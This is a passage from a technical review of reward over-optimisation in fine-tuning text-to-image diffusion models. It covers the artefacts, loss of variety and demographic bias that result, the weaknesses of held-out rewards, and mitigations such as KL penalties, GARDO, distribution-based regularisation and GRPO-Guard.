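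DPOK and similar methods can also miss the target distribution because they penalise divergence along the whole denoising path and always draw the starting noise x_T from the same distribution. Even with perfect optimisation, they tilt the image distribution separately for each starting noise and cannot make the starting noises that lead to better images more likely. The result equals the target tilted distribution only if the finished image is independent of x_T. This is roughly true only if the sampler adds plenty of fresh noise.

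Black and colleagues also tested reward-weighted regression, which trains the generator with its usual denoising loss on its own images, each weighted by exp(r/α). If the fit were exact, one round starting from the pretrained model would give the tilted distribution, and k rounds would give the tilted distribution for α/k. The fit approximately minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(p_tar ‖ p_θ), which becomes very large if the generator misses a mode of p_tar. Reward-weighted regression reached lower rewards than DDPO in all three tasks on which they compared the two, which may help to explain why policy gradients became the preferred method.

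The popular reverse-KL argument explains only part of what goes wrong in fine-tuning. It isn't needed to explain collapse in DDPO, which has no KL penalty, because a generator maximises DDPO's objective by producing only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. With a penalty, mode-seeking can explain why variety is lost, but not why the remaining images look bad. A generator that settled on one good mode would produce repetitive images that still looked good. For quality to fall as well, the generator has to settle on a mode that the reward model overrates.

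## What over-optimised images look like and how the damage is measured

Each reward model overrates different features, so the look of over-optimised images depends on the reward. In Black and colleagues' 2023 DDPO experiments, optimising for the LAION aesthetic predictor turned realistic pictures of animals into artistic drawings. A reward for small JPEG files removed the backgrounds and smoothed the rest. When the reward came from LLaVA's descriptions of the images, nearly all of them became more cartoonish, although nobody had asked for that style. Black and colleagues suggested that drawings may be more common than photographs in the training data for prompts such as a bear washing dishes, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. Only the second would be a way of exploiting the reward.

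The misspelt number above the turtles is a clearer case. It is a typographic attack, in which words written in an image change how a vision-language model interprets it. A person can count the turtles, but an automatic evaluation using a similar model could repeat the mistake.

### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues compared rewards more systematically. Their generator was Janus-Pro, which produces an image as a sequence of tokens instead of denoising it, so their results carry over to diffusion models only by analogy. They trained it with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

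- HPS, the human preference score;
- Grounding DINO, an object detector, which gives a high reward when it finds the objects that the prompt asks for;
- a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
- HPS and the detector together.

Eight scores were tracked during training. Optimising HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but the scores from the detector and the image-text judge fell. The HPS run collapsed shortly after step 1,200. When the detector or the judge was used as the reward, its own score rose steadily, but HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a model of technical image quality, all declined. PickScore, VQAScore (which tests whether an image shows what the prompt describes) and UnifiedReward, a general-purpose judge, did not rise consistently under any reward.

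Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, which became oversaturated and unrealistic as training went on, and objects became less accurate. Training on the detector or the judge produced plain scenes with the object in the middle. Other teams report similar patterns. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) lists bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people as features that reward models tend to overrate. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes recurring styles and colours under preference rewards. It found worse damage under rewards that check for specific objects, with backgrounds simplified or missing, which makes sense because a background doesn't raise a detector's score.

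Combining HPS with the detector produced steadier, more moderate gains on both, but the images were still oversaturated because most of the improvement in the combined reward still came from HPS. Combining rewards also can't correct an error they all share. Hong and colleagues found broken structure under all four rewards, such as impossible tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merging into a bear's head. A detector can recognise a bent racket as a racket, and HPS can score it highly for its colours.

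The 202 pairs of clean and flawed images mentioned earlier test whether reward models can detect such flaws. Both images in a pair share a prompt, and people labelled them. A model gets half a point if it scores both images equally.

| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
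| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| Image-text judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the results for HPS and DeQA are indistinguishable from chance, while the aesthetic predictor does worse than chance. The detector and the judge gave both images the same score on most pairs. When their scores differed, the clean image usually scored higher (46 times out of 59 for the detector). Optimising such a reward would neither favour artefacts nor discourage them. Hong and colleagues chose the pairs by hand, so these figures describe how well the reward models detect obvious flaws, not how often flaws occur. They then built an additional reward, ArtifactReward, that penalises such flaws directly.

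It is less clear whether the trained generators were worse overall. Hong and colleagues tested Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on WISE, a set of prompts that require some knowledge of the world, such as the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rated the images. The overall score is 70% consistency with the prompt, 20% realism and 10% aesthetics.

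| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Overall, 1B | Realism, 7B | Overall, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.451 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.329 | 0.517 | 0.469 |
| Image-text judge | 0.475 | 0.370 | 0.580 | 0.485 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.379 | 0.570 | 0.516 |

Every reward improved the small model on both measures, even though its images had visible artefacts. If GPT-4o's overall score were the true objective, none of these runs would meet Laidlaw and colleagues' condition for hacking, which requires a result worse than the pretrained model. With the larger model, however, HPS training lowered realism and the overall score, while GPT-4o's rating for aesthetics rose from 0.553 to 0.653. A weak generator can probably gain more from a crude reward before the reward's errors dominate. The combined reward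 had the best overall score at both model sizes, but it helped only partly, because the images kept their artefacts even though they improved on average.

### Loss of variety

Someone who sees one image at a time can't tell that the generator produces almost the same image every time. Measuring this similarity requires a set of images and a way to calculate the distance between them.

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes two images through a pretrained convolutional network and compares the activations. Despite its name, a higher value means the images are less alike. To measure diversity, researchers average it over many pairs. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* reports one average over all samples and another over samples that share a prompt. Reporting both matters because a generator with only one picture of a wolf and one of a bear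 could have a high overall average while its average within each prompt was close to zero.

Truncated CLIP entropy compares content more than texture. *Measuring Diversity in Co-creative Image Generation* (2024) defines it as follows. Encode the images with CLIP, compute the covariance matrix of the resulting vectors, and take its K largest eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_K. Then

TCE = (K/2) · log(2πe) + ½ · Σ_k log λ_k

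This is the entropy of a Gaussian fitted to the vectors, counting only the K directions in which they vary most. Halving the spread in each of those directions lowers the entropy by K · log 2. *SwiftExplorer* (2026) leaves out the constant term, so its values aren't directly comparable with those from the full formula.

Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the generated images with a reference set. It takes features from Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of each set:

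FID = ‖μ_gen − μ_ref‖² + Tr( Σ_gen + Σ_ref − 2(Σ_gen Σ_ref)^{1/2} )

*A Collaborative, Interactive and Context-Aware Drawing Agent for Co-Creative Design* (2022) notes that FID has correlated well with human judgements of quality. But FID is a poor measure of variety because, as *Random Network Distillation as a Diversity Metric* (2020) points out, it also responds to quality. It is even harder to interpret after reward optimisation. If the reference set consists of photographs, a shift towards drawings raises FID even when users like the drawings. If the reference set comes from the pretrained model, FID measures how far the generator has moved from that model, but not whether the change did any harm.

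LPIPS and CLIP entropy measure how much images differ, regardless of quality, so a generator whose images are all broken in different ways can score as diverse. Diversity scores are therefore informative only alongside a measure of quality.

These measures often fall during fine-tuning. *Towards Better Alignment* (2025) found less diversity after 25,600 reward queries, both with DDPO and with its own variant of it. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, examined the problem in more detail in a paper that also proposes a remedy and appeared at the CVPR conference in 2026. They use the term preference mode collapse for a generator that converges on a narrow range of high-scoring images. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

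- **Faces.** The prompts ask for portraits that differ in age, ethnicity, gender and features. A face-recognition network encodes each face, and the score is the average cosine similarity between pairs, so lower is better.
- **Styles.** The prompts name 27 styles of painting. For each generated image, the benchmark finds the nearest real painting in a feature space for style and counts how many different paintings turn up. It extrapolates that count to unlimited samples and divides by the same figure for a separate set of real paintings.
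- **Layout.** A detector draws boxes around the objects in several images from the same prompt. The score is one minus the average overlap of the boxes.
- **Tone.** The prompts ask for particular levels of saturation, brightness and contrast. The score adds up the standard deviations of the three across images.

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2.1 with three existing methods: DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and SRPO, which follows the reward model's gradient. GenEval, in the second row, tests whether images show the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

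| | Pretrained FLUX | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 (the reward) | 0.310 | 0.361 | 0.367 | 0.296 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.522 | 0.517 | 0.623 |
| Similarity of faces (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.348 | 0.391 | 0.259 |
| Coverage of styles | 0.179 | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.234 |
| Variety of layout | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.389 | 0.580 |
| Variety of tone | 0.408 | 0.259 | 0.168 | 0.352 |

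DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO raised the reward but lost variety on all four measures. Flow-GRPO kept only a quarter of the original style coverage. The generators produced nearly identical faces for different descriptions and ignored requests for dark or black-and-white images. SRPO seems to avoid most of this, but its HPS ended below the pretrained model's. Its good diversity scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a generator can reach a high reward without losing variety.

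Chen and colleagues also trained on HPS and the CLIP score together. With both GRPO methods, faces became at least as varied as in the pretrained model, but style coverage reached only 0.108 and 0.133. HPS rose less than before, so some of the improvement may come from weaker optimisation rather than the second reward.

DivGenBench mostly tests whether a generator responds to different instructions, and only its layout score compares images made for the same prompt. The scores for faces, styles and tone don't check that each image matches its own prompt, so a generator that painted Rococo when asked for Cubism, and Cubism when asked for Rococo, would get the same style score as one that painted both correctly.

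### Changes to the people in the pictures

Some losses of variety affect people directly. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined how reward optimisation changes the people in generated images. They used three one-step image generators and adjusted the starting noise along the reward model's gradient. The weights stayed fixed, so this kind of damage doesn't require fine-tuning.

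The test for sexualisation used prompts that specify race and gender, such as one for a Black woman holding a cellphone. A classifier checked the images for sexual content before and after optimisation. PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of images with such content by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The increase in exposed skin was 2.3 times as large for women. The sexual content included undressing, sexualised poses and nudity, none of which the prompts mentioned.

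For race, the team started with noise that produced a person of a particular group from a neutral prompt, such as one for a photo of a doctor, and then optimised the noise with the same prompt. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a reward that measures fine detail and is not trained on any data.

| Reward | Black subjects classified as White afterwards | White subjects still classified as White |
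|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% | 99.1% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 96.7% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 86.6% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 78.4% |
| Fine detail (control) | 10.4% | 90.3% |

In the control, which used a neutral reward, ten per cent of Black subjects changed category, so HPS and ImageReward caused most of the change. When the team minimised HPS and ImageReward instead of maximising them, the shares fell to 23.6% and 21.3%. Among existing pictures matched to differ mainly in the subject's race, HPS and ImageReward also generally ranked those of White people highest, even with unflattering prompts such as "dishonest".

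One weakness of the race measurement is that the classifier and HPS both use CLIP. The classifier compares an image's CLIP embedding with those of portraits whose subjects had stated their race, so optimising HPS might change the embedding more than the person's visible appearance. This can't fully explain the result, because ImageReward uses BLIP and had nearly the same effect, while PickScore uses CLIP and did not. The sexualisation result doesn't depend on the race classifier, but it also came from automatic classification. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that their categories simplify people's identities.

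### Held-out rewards

The usual test for over-optimisation is a held-out reward, a reward model used for evaluation but not for training. If the optimised score rises while the held-out one falls, the generator has probably begun to exploit the first. Some studies skip this test. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses HPS v2 as both the reward it optimises and its main metric. The resulting score shows how well the optimiser works, but over-optimisation would also raise it.

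*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) follows the more careful practice. It optimises HPS v2, PickScore or the aesthetic predictor, then evaluates the images with all three and with ImageReward. But only ImageReward doesn't start from CLIP, so if CLIP represents some flaw badly, the other three may all miss it.

A small calculation shows how shared errors distort the test. Let q be true quality, and suppose that

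- the optimised score is q + e + u,
- the held-out score is q + e + v,

where e is an error that both share, and u and v are separate errors. Let all four be independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for q and 0.3 for each of the errors. Among images whose optimised score is one point above average, true quality is 1/1.6, or about 0.63, above average, but the held-out score is 1.3/1.6, or about 0.81, above average. The held-out score overstates the real gain by 30%. If it shared no error with the optimised score, it would report the gain correctly. Normal errors like these only exaggerate an improvement. A rare, large error that both models share could conceal a decline.

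Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, give an example of this in which they optimised a current type of generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, for PickScore. Two held-out rewards rose, the aesthetic score from 6.56 to 6.92 and ImageReward from 0.96 to 1.11. But the team saw distorted styles and colours, and accuracy on GenEval's colour prompts fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Using a held-out reward with a different encoder evidently did not guarantee that the damage would be detected, perhaps because ImageReward and PickScore were trained on votes on similar images.

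A held-out reward that shares an encoder with the training reward can still reveal the damage. When Chen and colleagues trained on HPS with Flow-GRPO, the plain CLIP score fell from 0.315 to 0.283, while PickScore barely changed and ImageReward rose slightly. Whether a model looks damaged therefore depends heavily on which held-out reward a team reports.

Several reward models also struggle to tell whether the objects in an image are arranged as the prompt describes. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave reward models an image and two captions, only one of them correct, so random guessing would score 50%. CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 scored between 48.9% and 52.0% on WhatsUp, which tests where objects are, and between 54.2% and 56.8% on Winoground, whose captions use the same entities in different arrangements. They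 scored higher, between 81.6% and 96.1%, when the wrong caption added something that wasn't in the image. A held-out reward of this kind will therefore usually miss two objects in the wrong places, though it may notice an invented object.

Newer reward models start from stronger networks, but training on preferences can weaken their ability to judge whether an image matches its caption. HPSv3 scored 85.9% on WhatsUp and 66.9% on Winoground. Qwen2.5-VL, which Su and colleagues say HPSv3 was built on, scored 97.0% and 83.4% when they asked it directly whether the image matched the caption. They attribute the loss to ordinary preference data, in which the preferred image often differs from the other in style as well as content, so a reward model can predict votes without checking the details.

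*AsyncDiff* (2025) reports that some common metrics give higher scores to images with extra local detail but are relatively insensitive to subtle high-frequency artefacts and faint background noise.

Held-out rewards can also err in the other direction and penalise better images. Ba and colleagues call this a scoring paradox. They had a language model expand simple prompts into detailed ones, generated images from both versions, and scored all the images against the simple prompt. Their explanation treats the CLIP score as roughly

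I(v; t) / √( I(t) · I(v) )

where I(t) and I(v) are the amounts of information in the text and the image, and I(v; t) is the amount they share. Details that the prompt doesn't mention add to I(v) but not to I(v; t), so a richer image gets a lower score.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the richer images lowered the CLIP score from 0.340 to 0.326 and ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914. HPS fell only from 0.277 to 0.276, and PickScore from 22.03 to 22.01. In another test, PickScore scored the richer image above a user's preferred image from Pick-a-Pic 75% of the time. The paradox is therefore much stronger for plain CLIP than for the reward models that learned from votes. It also depends on the richer image being better, which Ba and colleagues assume in their labels. Someone who asked for a simple picture of a dog may not want an elaborate garden behind it, in which case the lower score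 is correct.

The paradox nevertheless means that a drop in one held-out reward is a reason to look at the images, not proof that they have become worse. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* treats CLIPScore and ImageReward as checks for over-optimisation, but both can fall because images have become more detailed. Black and colleagues' measurement for the "four wolves" prompt relied on a drop in the aesthetic score, but the predictor that gives this score failed Hong and colleagues' test for artefacts.

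### Human raters

Human raters are the most direct check, but many studies do without them. Black and colleagues inspected images themselves, Abdel Magid and colleagues used classifiers, and Hong and colleagues had people label the diagnostic pairs but used model judges for the trained generators' output. Three of the studies discussed here asked people to compare optimised images:

- Chen and colleagues had 20 evaluators choose the best of five models' images for 100 prompts. Another 20-person study covered variety, with 80 sets of images.
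- Ba and colleagues had ten annotators compare pairs of images for 300 prompts.
- *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) had 12 experts compare pairs for aesthetics, quality and faithfulness to the prompt, with 100 prompts for each reward.

The study of variety supports the automatic scores, as people could see the loss when they viewed a whole set of images. Evaluators chose the model that best reflected the requested diversity and avoided repetition. For tone, they chose the pretrained FLUX 26.7% of the time, compared with 10.3% for DanceGRPO and 7.7% for Flow-GRPO. For style, they chose FLUX 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%.

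These panels are small, and each team tested its own method against others, which may have influenced the choice of prompts and competitors. Choosing the best of several models also only ranks them, so the winner may have deteriorated too, unless the pretrained model is among the options, as it was in both of Chen and colleagues' studies. To find the point where optimisation starts to do harm, a team would have to collect human comparisons at several stages of training and plot them against the reward. Chen and colleagues and Ba and colleagues compared only finished models.

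## Limiting how far fine-tuning moves the model

Reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar images, so a generator that stays close to the pretrained model should produce fewer images that they score wrongly. The oldest ways to keep it close are stopping training early and penalising divergence from the pretrained model. Both reduce over-optimisation but also hold back improvements, a drawback that newer methods try to avoid.

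### Early stopping

Early stopping means ending training before the images deteriorate, or returning to a checkpoint from before they did. It needs no extra computation, but somebody has to choose the stopping point. Black and colleagues chose it by eye. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* that relying on a person to inspect images doesn't scale.

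The reward curve is little help in deciding when to stop training. *ReDiF* (2025) used reinforcement learning to cut Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 50 denoising steps to 5. With rewards based on an image's content, the images stopped improving between epochs 12 and 17 of 20, while the reward stayed high or kept rising. The point at which this happened depended on more than the reward, so a stopping point from one experiment may not suit another. A held-out reward can be used to decide when to stop, but only for damage that it can detect.

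A single stopping point is also a compromise between prompts. In Black and colleagues' run with four prompts, stopping when the held-out score for the wolf prompt began to fall would also have ended training on the other three.

### The fixed KL penalty

A KL penalty lets training continue but charges for distance from the pretrained model. Fan and colleagues compute it by adding up the divergences at the individual denoising steps. Liu and colleagues do the same for flow models, where the charge for one step of length Δt is

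(Δt/2) · ( σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t )² · ‖v_θ − v_pre‖²

Here v_θ and v_pre are the velocities that the fine-tuned and pretrained networks predict from the same noisy image. Liu and colleagues set the noise to σ_t = a·√(t/(1 − t)), with a constant a, which simplifies the charge to

(Δt/2) · (a/2 + 1/a)² · (1 − t)/t · ‖v_θ − v_pre‖²

For steps of equal length, the penalty for the same change in velocity is therefore 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. The sampler settles the layout early, near t = 0.9, and the details late, near t = 0.1.

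Supervised fine-tuning can use a simpler penalty. Fan and colleagues show that adding a constant to every image's reward, before using the reward as a training weight, limits the divergence KL(p_pre ‖ p_θ). A large constant makes the weights almost equal, so the generator mostly keeps imitating the pretrained model. Unlike the usual penalty, limiting this divergence makes the generator less likely to drop modes.

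Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a KL penalty and raised its accuracy on GenEval from 63% to 95%, while their measures of image quality hardly changed. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, image quality held up but the images became much less varied.

Liu and colleagues argue that a penalty does more than slow training down, so it is not equivalent to early stopping. A well-chosen penalty let their model reach the same high reward with better images, although training took longer. The clearest test comes from Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*. They fine-tuned the same generator with RAM, a method that applies the usual flow-model loss to the generator's own images and weights each image by its advantage. They evaluated every run at the first checkpoint that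 reached a given reward score, so all the runs stopped early at the same score. The rewards were GenEval and text accuracy, which measures whether the image spells the requested words correctly.

| Reward reached | KL weight | Distance from pretrained images (FID) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy 0.96 | 2 | 219.1 | 0.128 |
| Text accuracy 0.96 | 4 | 138.0 | 0.185 |
| Text accuracy 0.96 | 5 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
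| GenEval 0.95 | 1 | 132.9 | 0.163 |
| GenEval 0.95 | 2 | 117.0 | 0.170 |
| GenEval 0.95 | 3 | 113.2 | 0.184 |

At the same reward, a higher KL weight gave less drift and more variety, so the penalty did more than early stopping could. But on the text task, raising the weight from 4 to 5 changed little, and at 6 the model no longer reached the target reliably. Even the best settings reduced diversity considerably from the pretrained model's 0.258 on the text prompts and 0.302 on GenEval.

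The penalty also slows learning. He and colleagues trained the generator for 2,000 steps to draw the right number of objects, from one to nine, and then prompted it to draw ten.

| KL weight | Accuracy, 1 to 9 objects | Accuracy, 10 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 |

The pretrained model is bad at counting, so a penalty for moving away from it partly penalises learning to count. Even the exact optimum, the tilted distribution, keeps the pretrained model's odds between equally rewarded images. The penalty also grows as the generator moves further away, so it can outweigh the reward late in training.

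The penalty's effect also depends on the reference model. Text-to-image models normally generate with classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt, and their images are usually worse without it. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that a strong penalty for moving away from the unguided model can pull the generator towards low-quality images. It uses the guided model as the reference instead, and scales the penalty with the reward.

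### GARDO: penalising only suspicious images

He and colleagues argue that a penalty is useful only for images that the reward model overrates, and that for all other images it just slows learning. Their method, GARDO, looks for overrated images by comparing the training reward with other reward models. Different reward models use different scales, so GARDO first converts each score into a win rate, the share of the batch that scores lower:

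w(r(x_i)) = (1/B) · Σ_{j≠i} 1[ r(x_i) > r(x_j) ]

where B is the batch size and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The uncertainty of an image is then

U(x_i) = w(r(x_i)) − (1/K) · Σ_k w(r_k(x_i))

where r_1, …, r_K are the other reward models. He and colleagues use two, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Suppose an image beats 90% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, which is high. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest uncertainty, initially the top 10%. An image that the training reward underrates gets a negative U and escapes the penalty.

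During training, GARDO multiplies the 10% share by 1.1 when the batch's average uncertainty rises above its range over the last 20 epochs, and by 0.9 when the average falls below that range. However, this adjustment responds to tied scores rather than to how much the reward models disagree. In a batch without ties, win rates have the same average for every reward model, so U always averages zero. The average can move only when scores tie, for instance when many images spell their text perfectly.

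GARDO avoids tying the generator to a mediocre reference by replacing the reference with a copy of the current model whenever the divergence exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 gradient steps at the latest. A run of 2,000 steps uses about twenty references or more, so the penalty limits how fast the generator moves but not how far it ends up from the pretrained model.

GARDO also changes the advantages to favour variety. For each prompt it generates 24 images, encodes them with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, and finds each image's cosine distance d_i to its nearest neighbour in the group. It multiplies positive advantages by d_i, so a good image that nearly duplicates another is reinforced only weakly. It leaves negative advantages unchanged so that bad images get no boost for being unusual.

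He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. Some runs leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that can magnify trivial differences.

| | GenEval (the reward) | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
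| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| The same, with KL weight 0.01 | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the reward of unpenalised training with far less damage, and its images were more varied than the pretrained model's. In the counting test, it matched unpenalised training on one to nine objects and scored higher on ten (0.38 against 0.28).

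However, GARDO did not remove over-optimisation. HPSv3 and PickScore both ended below the pretrained model's values, HPSv3 by a clear margin. GARDO uses the aesthetic score and ImageReward to decide which images to penalise, so HPSv3 and PickScore are fairer checks. The CLIP score, which GARDO also doesn't use, rose from 28.2 to 29.4. The run with an ordinary KL penalty had the best HPSv3 score but a much lower reward, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better at equal reward.

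In a second experiment, He and colleagues repeated the test with DiffusionNFT, an algorithm that trains the velocity directly and doesn't need step probabilities. With an ordinary penalty, the model reached 0.90 on GenEval after 1,200 steps, with an HPSv3 score of 10.04. GARDO did clearly better here, reaching 0.95 after 400 steps with an HPSv3 score of 12.17, although its diversity score was 14.57, about a third below the pretrained model's.

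The gate can be no more reliable than its reward models, and the aesthetic predictor did worse than chance on Hong and colleagues' flawed images. If the training reward and the other two models all score an artefact highly, the estimated uncertainty stays low and the generator can learn the artefact without a penalty.

### Comparing finished images instead of denoising paths

The usual penalty charges for any change in the route from noise to image, even if the finished images keep exactly the same distribution. Passaro and colleagues therefore add a term that compares the finished images. They keep the usual penalty as well, because it stabilises training. Their objective is

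E_p[r(x)] − λ · R(p) − α · KL(p ‖ p_pre)

where R(p) measures how much the generator's distribution differs from the pretrained one, and λ is its weight. R describes a whole distribution and so has no value for a single image. But one can ask how fast R would change if the generator produced a particular image slightly more often. The negative of that rate, written r_R(x; p), works as an extra reward for the image. The optimum is then

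p*(x) = p_pre(x) · exp( (r(x) + λ · r_R(x; p*)) / α ) / Z

This is the tilted distribution with a corrected reward. The correction depends on p* itself, so training keeps re-estimating it from the generator's current images.

One choice of R is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which gives the correction

r_R(x; p) = (average distance from x to the generator's images) − (average distance from x to the pretrained model's images)

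with all images made for the same prompt. The distances are powers of the ordinary distance between the compressed codes in which the generator works, so this version needs no additional network. It uses eight pretrained images per prompt.

Suppose the pretrained model draws photographs and paintings equally often, and the distance between two images is 0 if they share a style and 1 if they don't. If fine-tuning has pushed the share of photographs to 90%, a photograph gets 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and a painting gets 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. At equal shares both get zero. An image also earns a bonus if it resembles a kind of picture that the pretrained model makes but the fine-tuned generator has stopped making. The reverse KL divergence gives no such bonus. Even with the bonus, the generator has to produce something similar to the missing kind before training can reward it.

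Passaro and colleagues also tried a version that uses the Fréchet distance, on which FID is based, and one that uses DreamSim, a network trained to judge visual similarity as people do. The DreamSim version only pushes the generator's images apart. Each result in the table is from the first checkpoint that reached a reward of 0.96.

| | GenEval: FID | GenEval: diversity | Text: FID | Text: diversity |
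|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| Best run with the KL penalty alone | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| With MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

The added terms reduced drift, increased variety, or both, beyond what any KL weight achieved alone. FID favours the version that trains on a Fréchet distance, and the diversity measure comes from DreamSim, so the MMD results are the most neutral. With MMD, drift fell clearly on both tasks and variety rose on GenEval, but the gain in variety on the text task was within the variation between runs. ImageReward and PickScore stayed about level with the KL-only runs, which suggests that single images looked no better. The extra terms added 3–9% to the time per training step, and the MMD version took about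 22% longer to reach its text target than the best KL-only run.

### Repairing the limit on each update

GRPO also clips the probability ratio ρ to keep one batch of images from moving the generator too far. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025; CVPR 2026) found that this clipping hardly restrains the updates that raise the reward.

For an image with a positive advantage, clipping stops the update once ρ exceeds 1 + ε. For an image with a negative advantage, it stops the update once ρ falls below 1 − ε. This works evenly only if the ratios spread evenly around 1. For a Gaussian step with standard deviation σ_t√Δt,

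log ρ = −‖Δμ‖² / (2σ_t²Δt) − (Δμ · ε_t) / (σ_t√Δt)

where Δμ is the old predicted mean minus the new one, and ε_t is the noise that the sampler drew. The noise term averages zero, but the squared term is always negative, so the logarithm of the ratio is below zero on average.

This shift in the ratios becomes a problem when the updates are large compared with the noise, as measured by s = ‖Δμ‖/(σ_t√Δt). When s is tiny, almost half of the ratios are above 1, but the share falls to 16% at s = 2 and to 2% at s = 4. The shift occurs in any model, including language models, because the average log-ratio is always minus a KL divergence, although Wang and colleagues describe it as peculiar to Gaussian steps.

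In Flow-GRPO, Wang and colleagues found no ratios above 1 + ε at any denoising step, but many below 1 − ε at the last step. Clipping therefore restrained some updates away from low-scoring images, but none towards high-scoring ones. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that if training makes only one update per batch, the old and new models are the same, so every ratio is 1, clipping has no effect, and only the KL penalty limits drift.

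GRPO-Guard removes the shift and rescales the result:

log ρ̂ = σ_t√Δt · ( log ρ + ‖Δμ‖² / (2σ_t²Δt) ) = −Δμ · ε_t

This averages zero and no longer depends directly on the noise level, so a single clipping range can work for all steps. Wang and colleagues also divide each step's loss by Δt. In Flow-GRPO, the size of the gradient varied about twentyfold between steps, which concentrated training on the low-noise steps. The two changes together reduced this variation to about 2.5-fold.

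The GRPO-Guard paper compares its method with Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and with DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev. Neither comparison used a KL penalty. The held-out score is the average of HPS v2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, and equals 1 for the pretrained model.

| Generator and training reward | Reward, standard | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Held-out, standard | Held-out, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
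| Stable Diffusion, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion, text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

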